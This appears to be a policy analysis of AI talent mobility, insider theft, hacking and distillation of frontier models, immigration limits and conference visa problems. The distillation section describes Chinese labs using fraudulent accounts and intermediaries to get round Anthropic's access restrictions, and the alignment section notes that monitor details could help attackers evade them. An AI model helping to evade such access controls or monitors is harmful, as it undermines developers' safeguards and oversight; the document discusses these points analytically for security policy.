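| Training data | Yes, if the insider is foreign | Rarely | No | Slightly, since people remember methods better than datasets | No |
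| Chip designs | Yes, if the insider is foreign | Rarely | No, a model's answers don't normally reveal them | Only if the limit applies before a foreign engineer learns them | No |

Publication is the simplest case. A lab can decide whether to publish a method or post a model's weights online, but once it does, a competitor in Beijing can use them, whoever wrote the paper.

### Insiders who copied files

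The best-documented theft from an AI company was by Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. During the same period Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

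On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The espionage counts required proof that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of this and threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, but upheld those for theft, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Chhabria wrote that nothing at trial tied Ding's colleagues in China to the government. The evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

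On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

It is unclear how much the theft helped anyone in China. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding "never used" the files and never transferred them or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Lyons (2026) disagrees in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, saying that the technology is gone and that Ding used the stolen designs to attract investors. The theft convictions don't settle this, because someone can steal a secret without passing it on.

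Lyons also complained that American prosecutors punish the individual thief but not the companies and investors behind the theft. The government has since partly addressed this. On 19 October it imposed sanctions on Ding's company, on the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and on three partnerships connected with MiraclePlus, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

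A bar on Chinese nationals would have kept Ding away from the files. A limit based on the export-law term "foreign person" would have done so only if he had no green card. Blocking uploads to personal accounts would have stopped him with or without a green card, and would also have stopped an American doing the same thing.

Chenguang Gong is a citizen of both the United States and China, so export law doesn't treat him as foreign. He pleaded guilty in July 2025 to stealing trade secrets and later received a 46-month sentence, almost four times as long as Ding's. The U.S. Department of Justice says he transferred more than 3,600 files from a company in the Los Angeles area, and that the stolen technology included systems for detecting missile launches.

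A rule aimed only at China would have missed an Israeli citizen working in Arizona, who pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor designs (The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*). It would also have missed the insider in one of Lyons's main examples, a Serbian engineer working in Austria for American Superconductor. In 2011 the Chinese wind-turbine maker Sinovel recruited the engineer to hand over American Superconductor's source code, and the US company lost more than $1 billion in market value.

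None of these three cases involved an AI model, and they can't show what share of thieves are Chinese. Lyons says the Justice Department brings only ten to twenty economic-espionage cases a year, while thousands of incidents occur. Companies often keep incidents quiet because disclosure can hurt their share price or provoke retaliation from China. The cases that reach court also depend on whom investigators look at, so if they mainly investigate people with ties to China, most of the thieves they find will have such ties.

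### Intrusions

In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. Toner classes this as a theft of algorithmic secrets. The attacker didn't need a job at OpenAI, so limiting what its foreign staff could see would not have stopped the theft unless one of them had helped.

In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American labs. Toner thinks much of it could probably help train advanced models. A lab's rules for its own staff don't protect data on a supplier's network, even if the lab bars every foreigner from seeing its own copy.

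Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, argues that insiders can make intrusions easier by telling hackers where to look and covering up the evidence afterwards. Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. But hackers can also keep their access for years without such help. Lyons describes how a group with ties to the Chinese military stayed inside the systems of Nortel, a Canadian telecoms company, for nearly a decade. Toner cites a 2024 analysis by the research organisation RAND, which found many areas where AI companies could improve their security immediately.

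### Distillation

Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also distil a lab's models by opening accounts, asking many questions and using the answers as training data.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. Mahmood notes that MiniMax alone accounted for more than 13 million.

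Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, more than nine times the February total for all three labs. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that these peaked at nearly 3 million a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic was accusing seven labs of distillation attacks.

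Nationality rules for staff do not apply here because the person asking the questions is a customer. Rules for customers are also hard to enforce. Anthropic already restricted access from China, but the labs got around this with false accounts and intermediaries that hid where requests came from.

Experts disagree about how much distillation helps. Toner says it can't be used to steal a whole model, public evidence doesn't show how much it has contributed, and it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. Five months later, in a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a stronger claim. They called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

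The agencies infer this mainly from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which are good evidence of effort but don't show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without the copying. Some of the agencies' dates also seem wrong. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025.

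Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, and Mahmood thinks independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce such a steady gap. Distillation could produce one, but so could reading American papers, hiring from American labs or having fewer advanced chips.

### Researchers who change jobs

Most know-how that moves between companies probably moves legally, when people change employers. Toner says researchers frequently carry algorithmic secrets to new companies and countries in their heads. Most training methods aren't on the US export-control list, so labs have to rely on confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law to protect them. These are difficult to enforce because it is hard to prove that someone used a remembered idea.

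The job-move data compiled by Li and colleagues fit the view that hiring spreads useful knowledge. Firms in a more central position in the network of AI job moves had higher market valuations the following year, after allowing for the size of their AI workforce. A one-standard-deviation improvement in position was associated with about 2.3% higher enterprise value. This may be because new staff brought valuable know-how, but promising firms also find it easier to recruit. The data leave out moves between regions, so they don't measure how often people take knowledge from California to China.

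A nationality limit can stop this kind of leak if it applies before a foreign researcher learns the secret. Imposing the limit later may prompt a researcher who already knows the secret to leave with it. The limit also has no effect on an American citizen who joins a foreign competitor.

### The argument from compulsion

The best argument for restricting Chinese nationals is that the Chinese state can force even loyal people to help it. Mahmood says Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires every Chinese citizen to cooperate with state intelligence work, and Lyons says those who refuse can go to prison.

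A researcher in San Francisco who wants nothing to do with Chinese intelligence may still have parents in Shanghai whom officials can threaten. Vetting can find hidden debts, false claims on a CV or undisclosed payments, but not a threat that nobody has made yet. A researcher who is threatened later has a strong reason to conceal it. A secret that fits in one sentence can be given away in a single conversation, and the lab may never find out.

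This makes an employee's good record less reassuring than it would be in most jobs. Mahmood argues that a company's secrets are only as safe as the least trustworthy researcher who knows them. The labs are also almost certainly attractive targets. At a House hearing in July 2026, former homeland-security official Frank Cilluffo said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, told the same committee that American counterintelligence had fallen far behind.

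Chinese police can't enforce Article 7 in California. To put pressure on someone there, officials need something they can threaten, such as a relative, a flat in Shanghai or the person's freedom on a visit home. Citizenship is a poor guide to who has such ties, so a nationality rule doesn't match the danger. A rule consistently based on those ties would cover Americans with family in China, and Title VII would generally prevent a private lab from excluding people because of their ancestry.

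Mahmood's estimate of the number of people at risk is also too loose. He starts from MacroPolo's finding that about 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and assumes that the vast majority are Chinese nationals. But MacroPolo's conference data don't include citizenship or describe the workforce of frontier labs.

The Ding case supports the argument less than Mahmood suggests. Mahmood told Congress in April that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted the thefts. The Justice Department announcement he cites doesn't mention such an encounter, and Chhabria later ruled that there was no sign at trial that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. The ruling concerns what prosecutors could prove, so it doesn't rule out contact with officials, but the evidence is strongest for money as the motive.

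Lyons also emphasises reward, citing the large bonuses Chinese recruitment programmes pay and the prestige recruits enjoy. Money can tempt Americans too.

There appears to be no public case of China coercing a frontier-lab employee into handing over model secrets. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because both the victim and the lab would have reasons to keep quiet. Labs can protect model weights from a coerced employee by requiring a second person to approve any copying. No similar safeguard protects an idea in someone's head, so the argument about coercion is strongest for algorithmic secrets, and the practical way to protect those is to tell fewer people.

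Toner similarly wants companies to have clearer legal authority to vet and monitor people with access to highly sensitive secrets. But she wants this done with "a scalpel", focusing on individuals, and warns against broad anti-immigrant measures.

### What a screen would catch

An example shows why it is hard to identify individual spies. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, one of whom is a spy, and a screen that catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. These numbers are illustrative, since labs don't publish the error rates of their checks.

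The screen has an 80% chance of flagging the spy and flags, on average, 5% of the 999 innocent staff, or 49.95 people. Each flagged person therefore has about a 1.6% chance of being the spy (0.8 ÷ 50.75). If the lab dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose about 50 innocent people and still have a 20% chance of keeping the spy.

Suppose that only 20 people can reach the weights. Screening only this group reduces false alarms to about one. Whether an alarm becomes more believable depends on how likely the spy is to be among them.

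| Group screened | Average number flagged | Chance that a flagged person is the spy |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 staff, one spy | 50.8 | 1.6% |
| 20 with weight access, spy no likelier to be there than anywhere else | 1.0 | 1.6% |
| 20 with weight access, 25% chance that the spy is among them | 1.2 | 17% |
| 20 with weight access, spy certainly among them | 1.8 | 46% |

The second row shows that a smaller group doesn't by itself make the screen more accurate. The last two rows are more realistic if a foreign service tries hard to get someone near the weights. In every version, the lab can investigate one or two people carefully, which it couldn't do for 51.

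A second, independent check with the same error rates would reduce the 51 people to about three, and each would have roughly a 20% chance of being the spy. But the two checks together would miss the spy 36% of the time. A second check would help less if it flagged people for the same reason as the first, such as having relatives in China.

Background checks are less useful when the spy has been coerced. If the spy is an ordinary employee whom officials began to threaten last month, a check may have only a 20% chance of flagging them. The chance that a flagged person is the spy then falls to 0.4%.

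A nationality rule is a cruder screen. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 staff are Chinese citizens and there is an 80% chance that the spy is one of them. Barring all 100 would remove the spy as often as the first screen did, but exclude about 99 innocent people instead of 50. The rule does have the advantage of working equally well against a coerced spy with no suspicious record. If the chance that the spy is a Chinese citizen is lower than 80%, the rule is less likely to catch the spy but excludes just as many people.

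### Whether alignment methods should be secret

Leaks of alignment research are less clearly harmful than the discussion so far assumes, because a competitor who learns how to make a model honest may build a safer one. Anthropic warns that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If Chinese labs are already acquiring American models' abilities this way, withholding safety methods could leave the world with models that are just as capable but have weaker safeguards.

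A competitor that learns the method may still choose not to use it. A monitor that checks a model's actions, for example, uses computing power and may slow the product, so a company in a hurry could leave it out even if it had full instructions for building it.

Some alignment methods also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, grew partly out of alignment research and helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. The American agencies say that Chinese companies used distillation to improve their own reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, which labs use to make models both safer and more useful. Leaked details of this kind of training could therefore help a rival catch up, even if researchers developed the method for safety.

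How much a leak matters depends partly on how long technical leads last. Abiri (2025) points out in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and argues that countries shouldn't give up safety rules for such a brief advantage. The same reasoning suggests that keeping safety methods secret gains little time. But a short lead can also make a leak matter more. If the lead is only the seven months that Mahmood cites, a leak that saved a competitor three months would remove almost half of it.

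Toner wants labs to disclose more about their test results, the goals they train their models to pursue, and their reasons for thinking a model is safe enough. This information overlaps very little with what labs should protect, namely the architectures, training recipes and datasets that a competitor would most want. If some details may be too sensitive to publish, she suggests giving them to the government or an independent auditor.

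Other safety knowledge needs protection because anyone who gets it could misuse it. The answers to a biological-weapons evaluation could help someone make a weapon. Details of a monitor could help an attacker avoid it, and the agencies say that Chinese companies already test the answers they receive for signs of countermeasures. An American criminal could misuse this information too, so these dangers justify strict access rules for everyone on the project.

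Most interpretability and evaluation research could be open under this approach, and a foreign researcher who worked on it would learn little that the lab wasn't willing to publish. Training methods that improve both safety and capability are harder to handle. A lab could publish evidence that such a method works and withhold the details, but outside researchers couldn't then check the result or use the method to make their own models safer.

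## What concentrating talent gains and what restrictions cost

Someone who reads a lab's published safety research learns the results, but misses much of what the lab's staff learn from unreleased models and from each other. If missing this lowers the quality of outsiders' work, visa rules and access limits hold back safety research even when the people they exclude continue their research elsewhere.

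### Why it might help to work near the models

The clearest advantage of concentrating talent is access to unreleased systems. Some projects require examining a model's internals, which researchers can do only if the lab lets them. It is less clear that they need to live near the lab to get access. Britain's AI Security Institute, based in London, helped test Fable 5 before its release.

Researchers who work together also pick up tacit knowledge, skills that people seldom write down, such as recognising that a surprising result is a bug. Li, of the Singapore research institute RSIS, predicts in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that elite researchers and founders will keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers move less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer", Li says. This is a forecast, and tacit knowledge is hard to measure directly.

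*Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (Yan, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect evidence from American professors in all subjects. It links 236,394 professors to their publications from 2011 to 2020. About 11% had earned their highest degree abroad, but this group produced 14% to 16% of the most-cited 1% of papers. The difference shrank substantially among professors of the same rank, in the same field and year, at the same university. Foreign-trained professors also had larger networks of past co-authors, and a larger network was more strongly associated with later highly cited work for them than for American-trained professors.

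These results fit the idea that good surroundings and colleagues improve research. But strong universities also hire people who would do well anywhere, and the data leave out companies, where many alignment researchers work.

The evidence on mentoring is weaker. Most early MATS alumni went on to safety work, but the fellowship chose applicants who already wanted to do that work. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, but no such comparison seems to be public.

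Among the possible benefits of concentrating talent, influence on labs' decisions has the least evidence. A safety researcher on a lab's staff can object to a release before it happens, while an outsider usually hears about it afterwards. There appears to be no study of how often such objections change the decision, and labs rarely publish their internal disagreements. Concentration may also narrow the range of ideas in the field.

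### What firms do when they can't get visas

The best causal evidence on visa limits comes from multinational companies in the 2000s. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2020) uses two research designs and combines US visa records with data on US multinationals' activity at home and abroad.

The first design relied on the tighter H-1B cap of 2004, which hurt some firms much more than others. Firms that had depended heavily on H-1B workers increased employment at their foreign affiliates by 27% more than less dependent firms did, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020). This comparison alone could mislead, because the dependent firms might have been about to expand abroad anyway.

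The second design reduces that problem by using the 2007 and 2008 H-1B lotteries, in which luck helped decide which firms got fewer visas than they wanted. Firms with bigger shortfalls were more likely to open foreign affiliates and hired more people at their existing ones.

The paper estimates that for every 100 visa rejections, the average multinational hires 40 people abroad and the most global firms hire 90. NBER gives a slightly lower average of about 30 jobs for every 100 unfilled H-1B posts. Most of the growth was in India, China and Canada, and the effect was strongest at firms that did a lot of research and development. Microsoft, for example, moved more of its activity to Vancouver, three hours from its Seattle headquarters.

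These figures are job totals and don't track individuals, so the person who lost the visa may not be the one who got the job in Vancouver. They also predate frontier labs and widespread remote work. Still, the difference between firms probably holds today. A lab with a large London office can move a post there, but a safety nonprofit with one office in Berkeley may have to leave the post empty. Glennon testified to the Senate Budget Committee that start-ups are more likely to fail when they can't hire immigrants. A grant-funded nonprofit may survive the loss but still drop a project.

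### What AI researchers thought of visas in 2019

*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021), an often-quoted survey, found that 69% of AI researchers in the United States considered visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to high-quality research there. The researchers answered in September and October 2019, so the figure does not reflect the effects of the pandemic, the $100,000 payment or the weighted H-1B draw.

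The survey team contacted 3,030 people with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed the survey. People with visa trouble might have been keener to reply, but this is less likely because the immigration questions were only part of a longer survey about AI. Of the respondents, 209 lived in the United States. The corresponding figures for Britain (44%) and Canada (29%) are based on only 54 and 22 residents.

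The question was about obstacles facing foreign researchers and students, so an American could answer yes because of a colleague's experience. Asked what would matter in their own decision to move, 91% of respondents chose professional opportunities and 24% chose immigration difficulties where they lived. Among US residents with a foreign first degree, 40% chose immigration difficulties.

Zwetsloot and colleagues also cite an earlier CSET survey of people with AI doctorates from American universities. Of those who had left the country, 33% called the US immigration system highly relevant to their decision, while 58% said the same of job opportunities and 57% of family and friends. Easier visas might have kept some of them, but many had other reasons to go.

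Even so, America was by far the most popular destination in 2019. Of the respondents living elsewhere, 58% gave themselves more than a one-in-four chance of moving there within three years, compared with 35% for Britain.

### The China Initiative and scientists who went home

In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to stop Chinese economic espionage. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the programme investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged about two dozen. Many cases concerned failure to disclose links with Chinese institutions on grant applications. Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, lost his laboratory and research group after he was arrested in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. The department stopped using the name "China Initiative" in early 2022.

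Xie and colleagues used affiliations on more than 2.3 million papers to identify Chinese-origin researchers who had moved from the United States back to China. By 2018, the number of junior scientists returning each year was already four to five times its 2005–2010 level, and the number of experienced scientists was three to four times higher. The rise then accelerated, and in 2021 returns outside the life sciences reached five to six times the 2005–2010 level.

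Most of this growth came before the initiative, when Chinese universities were already offering more money and better jobs. The initiative, the pandemic and wider hostility towards Chinese people may each explain some of the later acceleration. A comparison with Indian scientists in America, for instance, would have helped separate these causes.

The same team surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, and this was more common in engineering and computer science than in other fields.

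The respondents were volunteers, and the authors warn that the likely biases exaggerate the initiative's effect. They also note that very few scientists had returned compared with the number who stayed. The survey is good evidence that fear was widespread in 2022, but a poor basis for predicting how many people will move.

### Who stays and who no longer comes

Through 2018, nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in America stayed there for at least five years, according to older CSET data.

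The follow-up by Sheehan and Zhuang suggests that this continued for people who were already established. Of 100 researchers, 87 were still at US institutions after six years, which means about 2% left each year. With a sample this small, the true share who stayed could easily be anywhere from 79% to 92%. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were still in training.

The ten who went to Chinese institutions had a disproportionate influence. Five became professors at leading universities, two took senior posts at large technology companies and two founded start-ups. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. The study doesn't separate safety research from other AI work, so it can't show whether safety researchers are more likely to stay than other AI researchers.

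More recent counts look worse for the United States. In September 2026 the think tank Carnegie China published a study of authors at NeurIPS 2025. The share working in China had risen from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6%, while the American share had fallen from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. In The Economist's smaller sample from the same conference, the shares were 37% for China and 32% for the United States.

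Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, explains that analysts Damien Ma and Binyi Yang used career histories that researchers entered on the conference's submission website. They fully traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors. If Chinese authors fill in their profiles more or less thoroughly than others, the exact shares will be wrong. But both counts put China ahead, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gap.

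In the study, the United States kept 89% of its own talent, while Europe kept 60%. The share of US-based researchers with a first degree from China rose by four percentage points, so US institutions rely more on Chinese graduates than before, even though more of those graduates now stay in China.

Net movement into the United States has fallen too. Stanford HAI reports an 80% drop in the last year alone, to the lowest rate in more than a decade, though more AI researchers still arrive than leave, according to Fortune's (2026) article on the same data. China's gains come mainly from keeping its own graduates. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way.

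Visa rules probably explain only part of the fall in arrivals. The Carnegie China analysts cite both tighter US rules and more AI jobs in China. The latest H-1B restrictions can't have had much effect on their figures, because the $100,000 payment began less than three months before the December 2025 conference.

Students may overstate how much new rules would deter them. Kraus describes a survey about a 2025 proposal to limit student stays to four years, which is shorter than most doctorates. Among foreign students who planned to complete a doctorate and stay in America, 18% said they would definitely not have come under such a rule, and another 31% said they probably would not have. Kraus also notes that some observers expected foreign enrolment to fall steeply in 2025, but early government data suggested a milder drop.

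### Where DeepSeek's staff trained

DeepSeek is a test of how much a strong AI lab needs people with American experience. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to trace the researchers credited on the company's first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

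A June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covered seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had wholly Chinese careers, a proportion almost unchanged from before. The proportion was lower in the core team, where ten of the 31 people who appear on every paper had such careers. Eighty authors had some American affiliation, and they were the most cited group.

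The catalogue can understate or overstate researchers' American experience. It takes affiliations from publications, so someone who took a master's degree in California without publishing would appear never to have left China. It can also merge people who share a name. The 2025 study lists some of DeepSeek's authors as currently at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which is hard to believe of people building language models in China. Merged records like these would exaggerate the authors' American experience and citations.

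A sample of DeepSeek's authors can't establish whether researchers who train in America tend to leave, because DeepSeek is a Chinese company and those who stayed in America would hardly ever appear in the sample. The fact that 70.3% of its internationally mobile authors ended up in China therefore doesn't support the Hoover Institution's conclusion that American institutions train researchers who then leave. Sheehan and Zhuang started with researchers in America and found that most remained. DeepSeek's record is better evidence that a Chinese lab can get close to the frontier with a staff that American visa rules mostly never affected.

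### Whether limits on immigration would slow AI

People who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether countries should admit more foreign researchers. Supporters of open immigration say it strengthens safety teams and keeps the leading developers in countries where courts, legislators and the press can hold them to account. Some want to combine easier visas with stricter security at labs, so that the United States builds a large enough lead to slow down alone if it has to. Opponents reply that most researchers a country admits will make AI more capable, so admitting fewer would give safety research more time.

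The opponents are right that most migrant AI researchers don't work on safety. No dataset shows the exact share, but two comparisons give a rough range. The field's estimated 1,100 dedicated posts worldwide equal only 0.5% of the 220,520 AI authors and inventors Stanford HAI counts in the United States alone. By a broader measure, 8.3% of the papers at two leading conferences in 2026 dealt with safety. If migrants resemble other researchers, between five and 83 of every 1,000 work on safety. Many of the rest don't speed up frontier models, because they work on things like medical imaging or crop forecasts.

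Limits remove safety researchers too, so a small safety share doesn't prove that limits help. Suppose a limit removes a share x of the people who make AI more capable and a share y of safety researchers, and that progress slows by e times x, where e is below 1 because progress depends on computing power as well as people. Reaching any level of capability then takes 1/(1−ex) times as long, and the total safety work done by that point is multiplied by (1−y)/(1−ex). It increases only if y is smaller than ex. The table assumes that x is 10% and e is 0.5.

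| Safety researchers lost | Extra time | Change in total safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.3% | +3.2% |
| 5% | 5.3% | None |
| 10% | 5.3% | −5.3% |
| 20% | 5.3% | −15.8% |

With these illustrative numbers, a limit that affects both groups equally reduces the amount of safety work done in time. To increase it, the limit would have to spare safety researchers. Current American rules may well do the reverse, because the weighted draw and the proposed H-1B fee burden a small nonprofit more than a frontier lab, although neither applies to nonprofits that qualify for the research exemption.

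The government could in principle refuse visas for capabilities work and grant them for safety work. Officials would struggle to tell the two apart, because methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback are used for both.

The calculation counts only hours of research. Extra months could be worth more than the table implies if governments used them to pass laws, or if solving some safety problems depends more on time than on staff. This is probably the strongest argument for limits.

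The table also assumes that people who are refused a visa stop working on AI, but most don't. Glennon's estimate for the most global firms implies that they replace nine in ten of the lost workers abroad. If labs did the same, a 10% loss of capabilities staff would shrink to 1%, and the delay would fall from 5.3% to 0.5%. These lower figures still don't account for people who join a different employer.

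Moving researchers away from the main centres could still slow their work. *High-Skilled Immigration and International Students Are Good For the U.S*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that tighter student and H-1B visas harm innovation worldwide as well as American competitiveness. Someone who wants slower AI could accept that claim and support the restrictions for that reason. The size of the slowdown depends on how much researchers gain from working near each other, and the evidence on that is only suggestive. Safety researchers who were kept away from the main centres would lose the same benefits.

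Rival developers also gain some of the people America loses. Besides Yang, the computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles, and became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, Simon (2026) argues that closing American universities to Chinese students could weaken the United States more than it harms China. For people worried about AI risk, the danger is that a smaller American lead would make it harder for American labs to slow down.

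Supporters of open immigration can overstate how much it would extend the American lead in AI. Chinese models trail American ones by only about seven months on average, and more than half of DeepSeek's known authors never left China, so easier visas are unlikely to create a lead long enough for a lengthy pause. Supporters have a stronger argument about accountability. In June 2026 the Commerce Department got Anthropic to switch off two models within hours, which it could not have done to a lab in Beijing. Whether a government would use such power to make AI safer is a political question that we can't answer with migration data.

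On this evidence, broad immigration limits look like a poor way to gain time for safety research. They delay capabilities only slightly if the work moves abroad, and they can easily hinder safety research more than they help it.

A third proposal is to attract Chinese researchers to countries with smaller AI industries, such as Canada, Switzerland or Australia, which might slow Chinese labs without speeding up American ones. It would work only for people who would otherwise have stayed in China, since someone who chose Toronto over San Francisco would weaken American labs instead. Canada is also one of the places where American multinationals expanded when they could not get enough H-1B visas, so a researcher who moved to Toronto might still work for an American company.

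## Effects on international safety cooperation

Safety researchers in different countries can collaborate without emigrating, by meeting at conferences, visiting each other, writing joint papers and testing the same models. But people, files or access to models must still cross borders, and visa decisions, sanctions, export controls or the researchers' own governments can obstruct this.

### Visas for conferences

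Conference travellers usually need only a short-term visitor visa, but they often have to persuade an officer that they will go home afterwards. In November 2019, the organisers of NeurIPS in Vancouver said Canada had refused visas to 15 of a group of 44 people due to attend its Black in AI workshop. ICLR chose Addis Ababa for its 2020 meeting partly because of such refusals, though the meeting was then held online because of the pandemic.

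Visa timing is another obstacle. NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2026* (2026) warns that workshop authors who wait for acceptance before applying for a US visa will very likely not get a decision in time. It advises them to register and apply early, and gives those who do a later cancellation deadline. A junior safety researcher submitting a first paper to a workshop must therefore start the process before knowing whether the paper will be accepted.

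Some researchers don't try to attend conferences in the United States, partly because visas are hard to get. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter for its article *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* that difficulty getting American visas was one reason for never attending NeurIPS. The current US entry bans make this worse, since Iranian and Nigerian citizens generally can't get a visitor visa.

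In 2025 NeurIPS met in San Diego and, for the first time, also in Mexico City, citing rising attendance and visa difficulties. The Mexico City site had about 500 places and gave priority to authors who couldn't travel to San Diego. A group of European researchers separately organised EurIPS in Copenhagen, which one of them, Søren Hauberg, described as a home for people who felt "intellectually homeless", according to *Scientists skip key US meetings* (2025).

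The main NeurIPS 2026 meeting starts in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller ones in Atlanta and Paris. NeurIPS's *Future Meetings* lists Europe for 2027 and the western United States for 2028. Extra sites let more authors present in person, but someone in Paris won't run into a possible collaborator in Sydney.

Organisers rarely publish visa refusals, so it is hard to say how many people visa rules keep away. A hint comes from another field, neuroscience, where attendance at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting in the United States fell by only 6% in 2025 but the number of countries represented fell from 88 to 73. *Scientists skip key US meetings* cautions that the reasons for such falls were complex.

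Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and research groups, wants the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, to create a reciprocal visa class for AI specialists. It also urges conference organisers to brief the host government long before visa applicants go to a consulate.

### Sanctions on authors and reviewers

American sanctions can affect researchers who never leave their home country. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of "specially designated nationals" (SDNs), people and organisations with whom Americans generally may not do business. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* treats peer review, editing and publishing as services that the law forbids NeurIPS to provide to anyone on the list or affiliated with someone on it.

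On 23 March 2026 the conference published a handbook that linked to a much broader OFAC database. The change appeared to exclude Chinese companies such as Huawei and SenseTime, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Both are on a list that restricts American investment in them, not the review of their papers.

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential state-backed body, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", as Tang (2026) reports in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. CAST stopped paying for Chinese scholars to attend and said it would not count papers at the 2026 conference when evaluating research funding. At least six scholars publicly turned down invitations to serve as area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, according to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate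 From Geopolitics* (2026). Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to a listed institution, refused to review.

NeurIPS reversed the policy after four days and restored the earlier rule, which Baptista notes had covered only the SDN list. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and the foundation's lawyers, and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations.

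In mid-April, CAST was still refusing to count the papers. A Chinese scientist who had been an area chair told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit, for fear that it would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. By then, American law allowed a safety researcher at Tsinghua to submit, but concern about their career in China gave them a reason not to.

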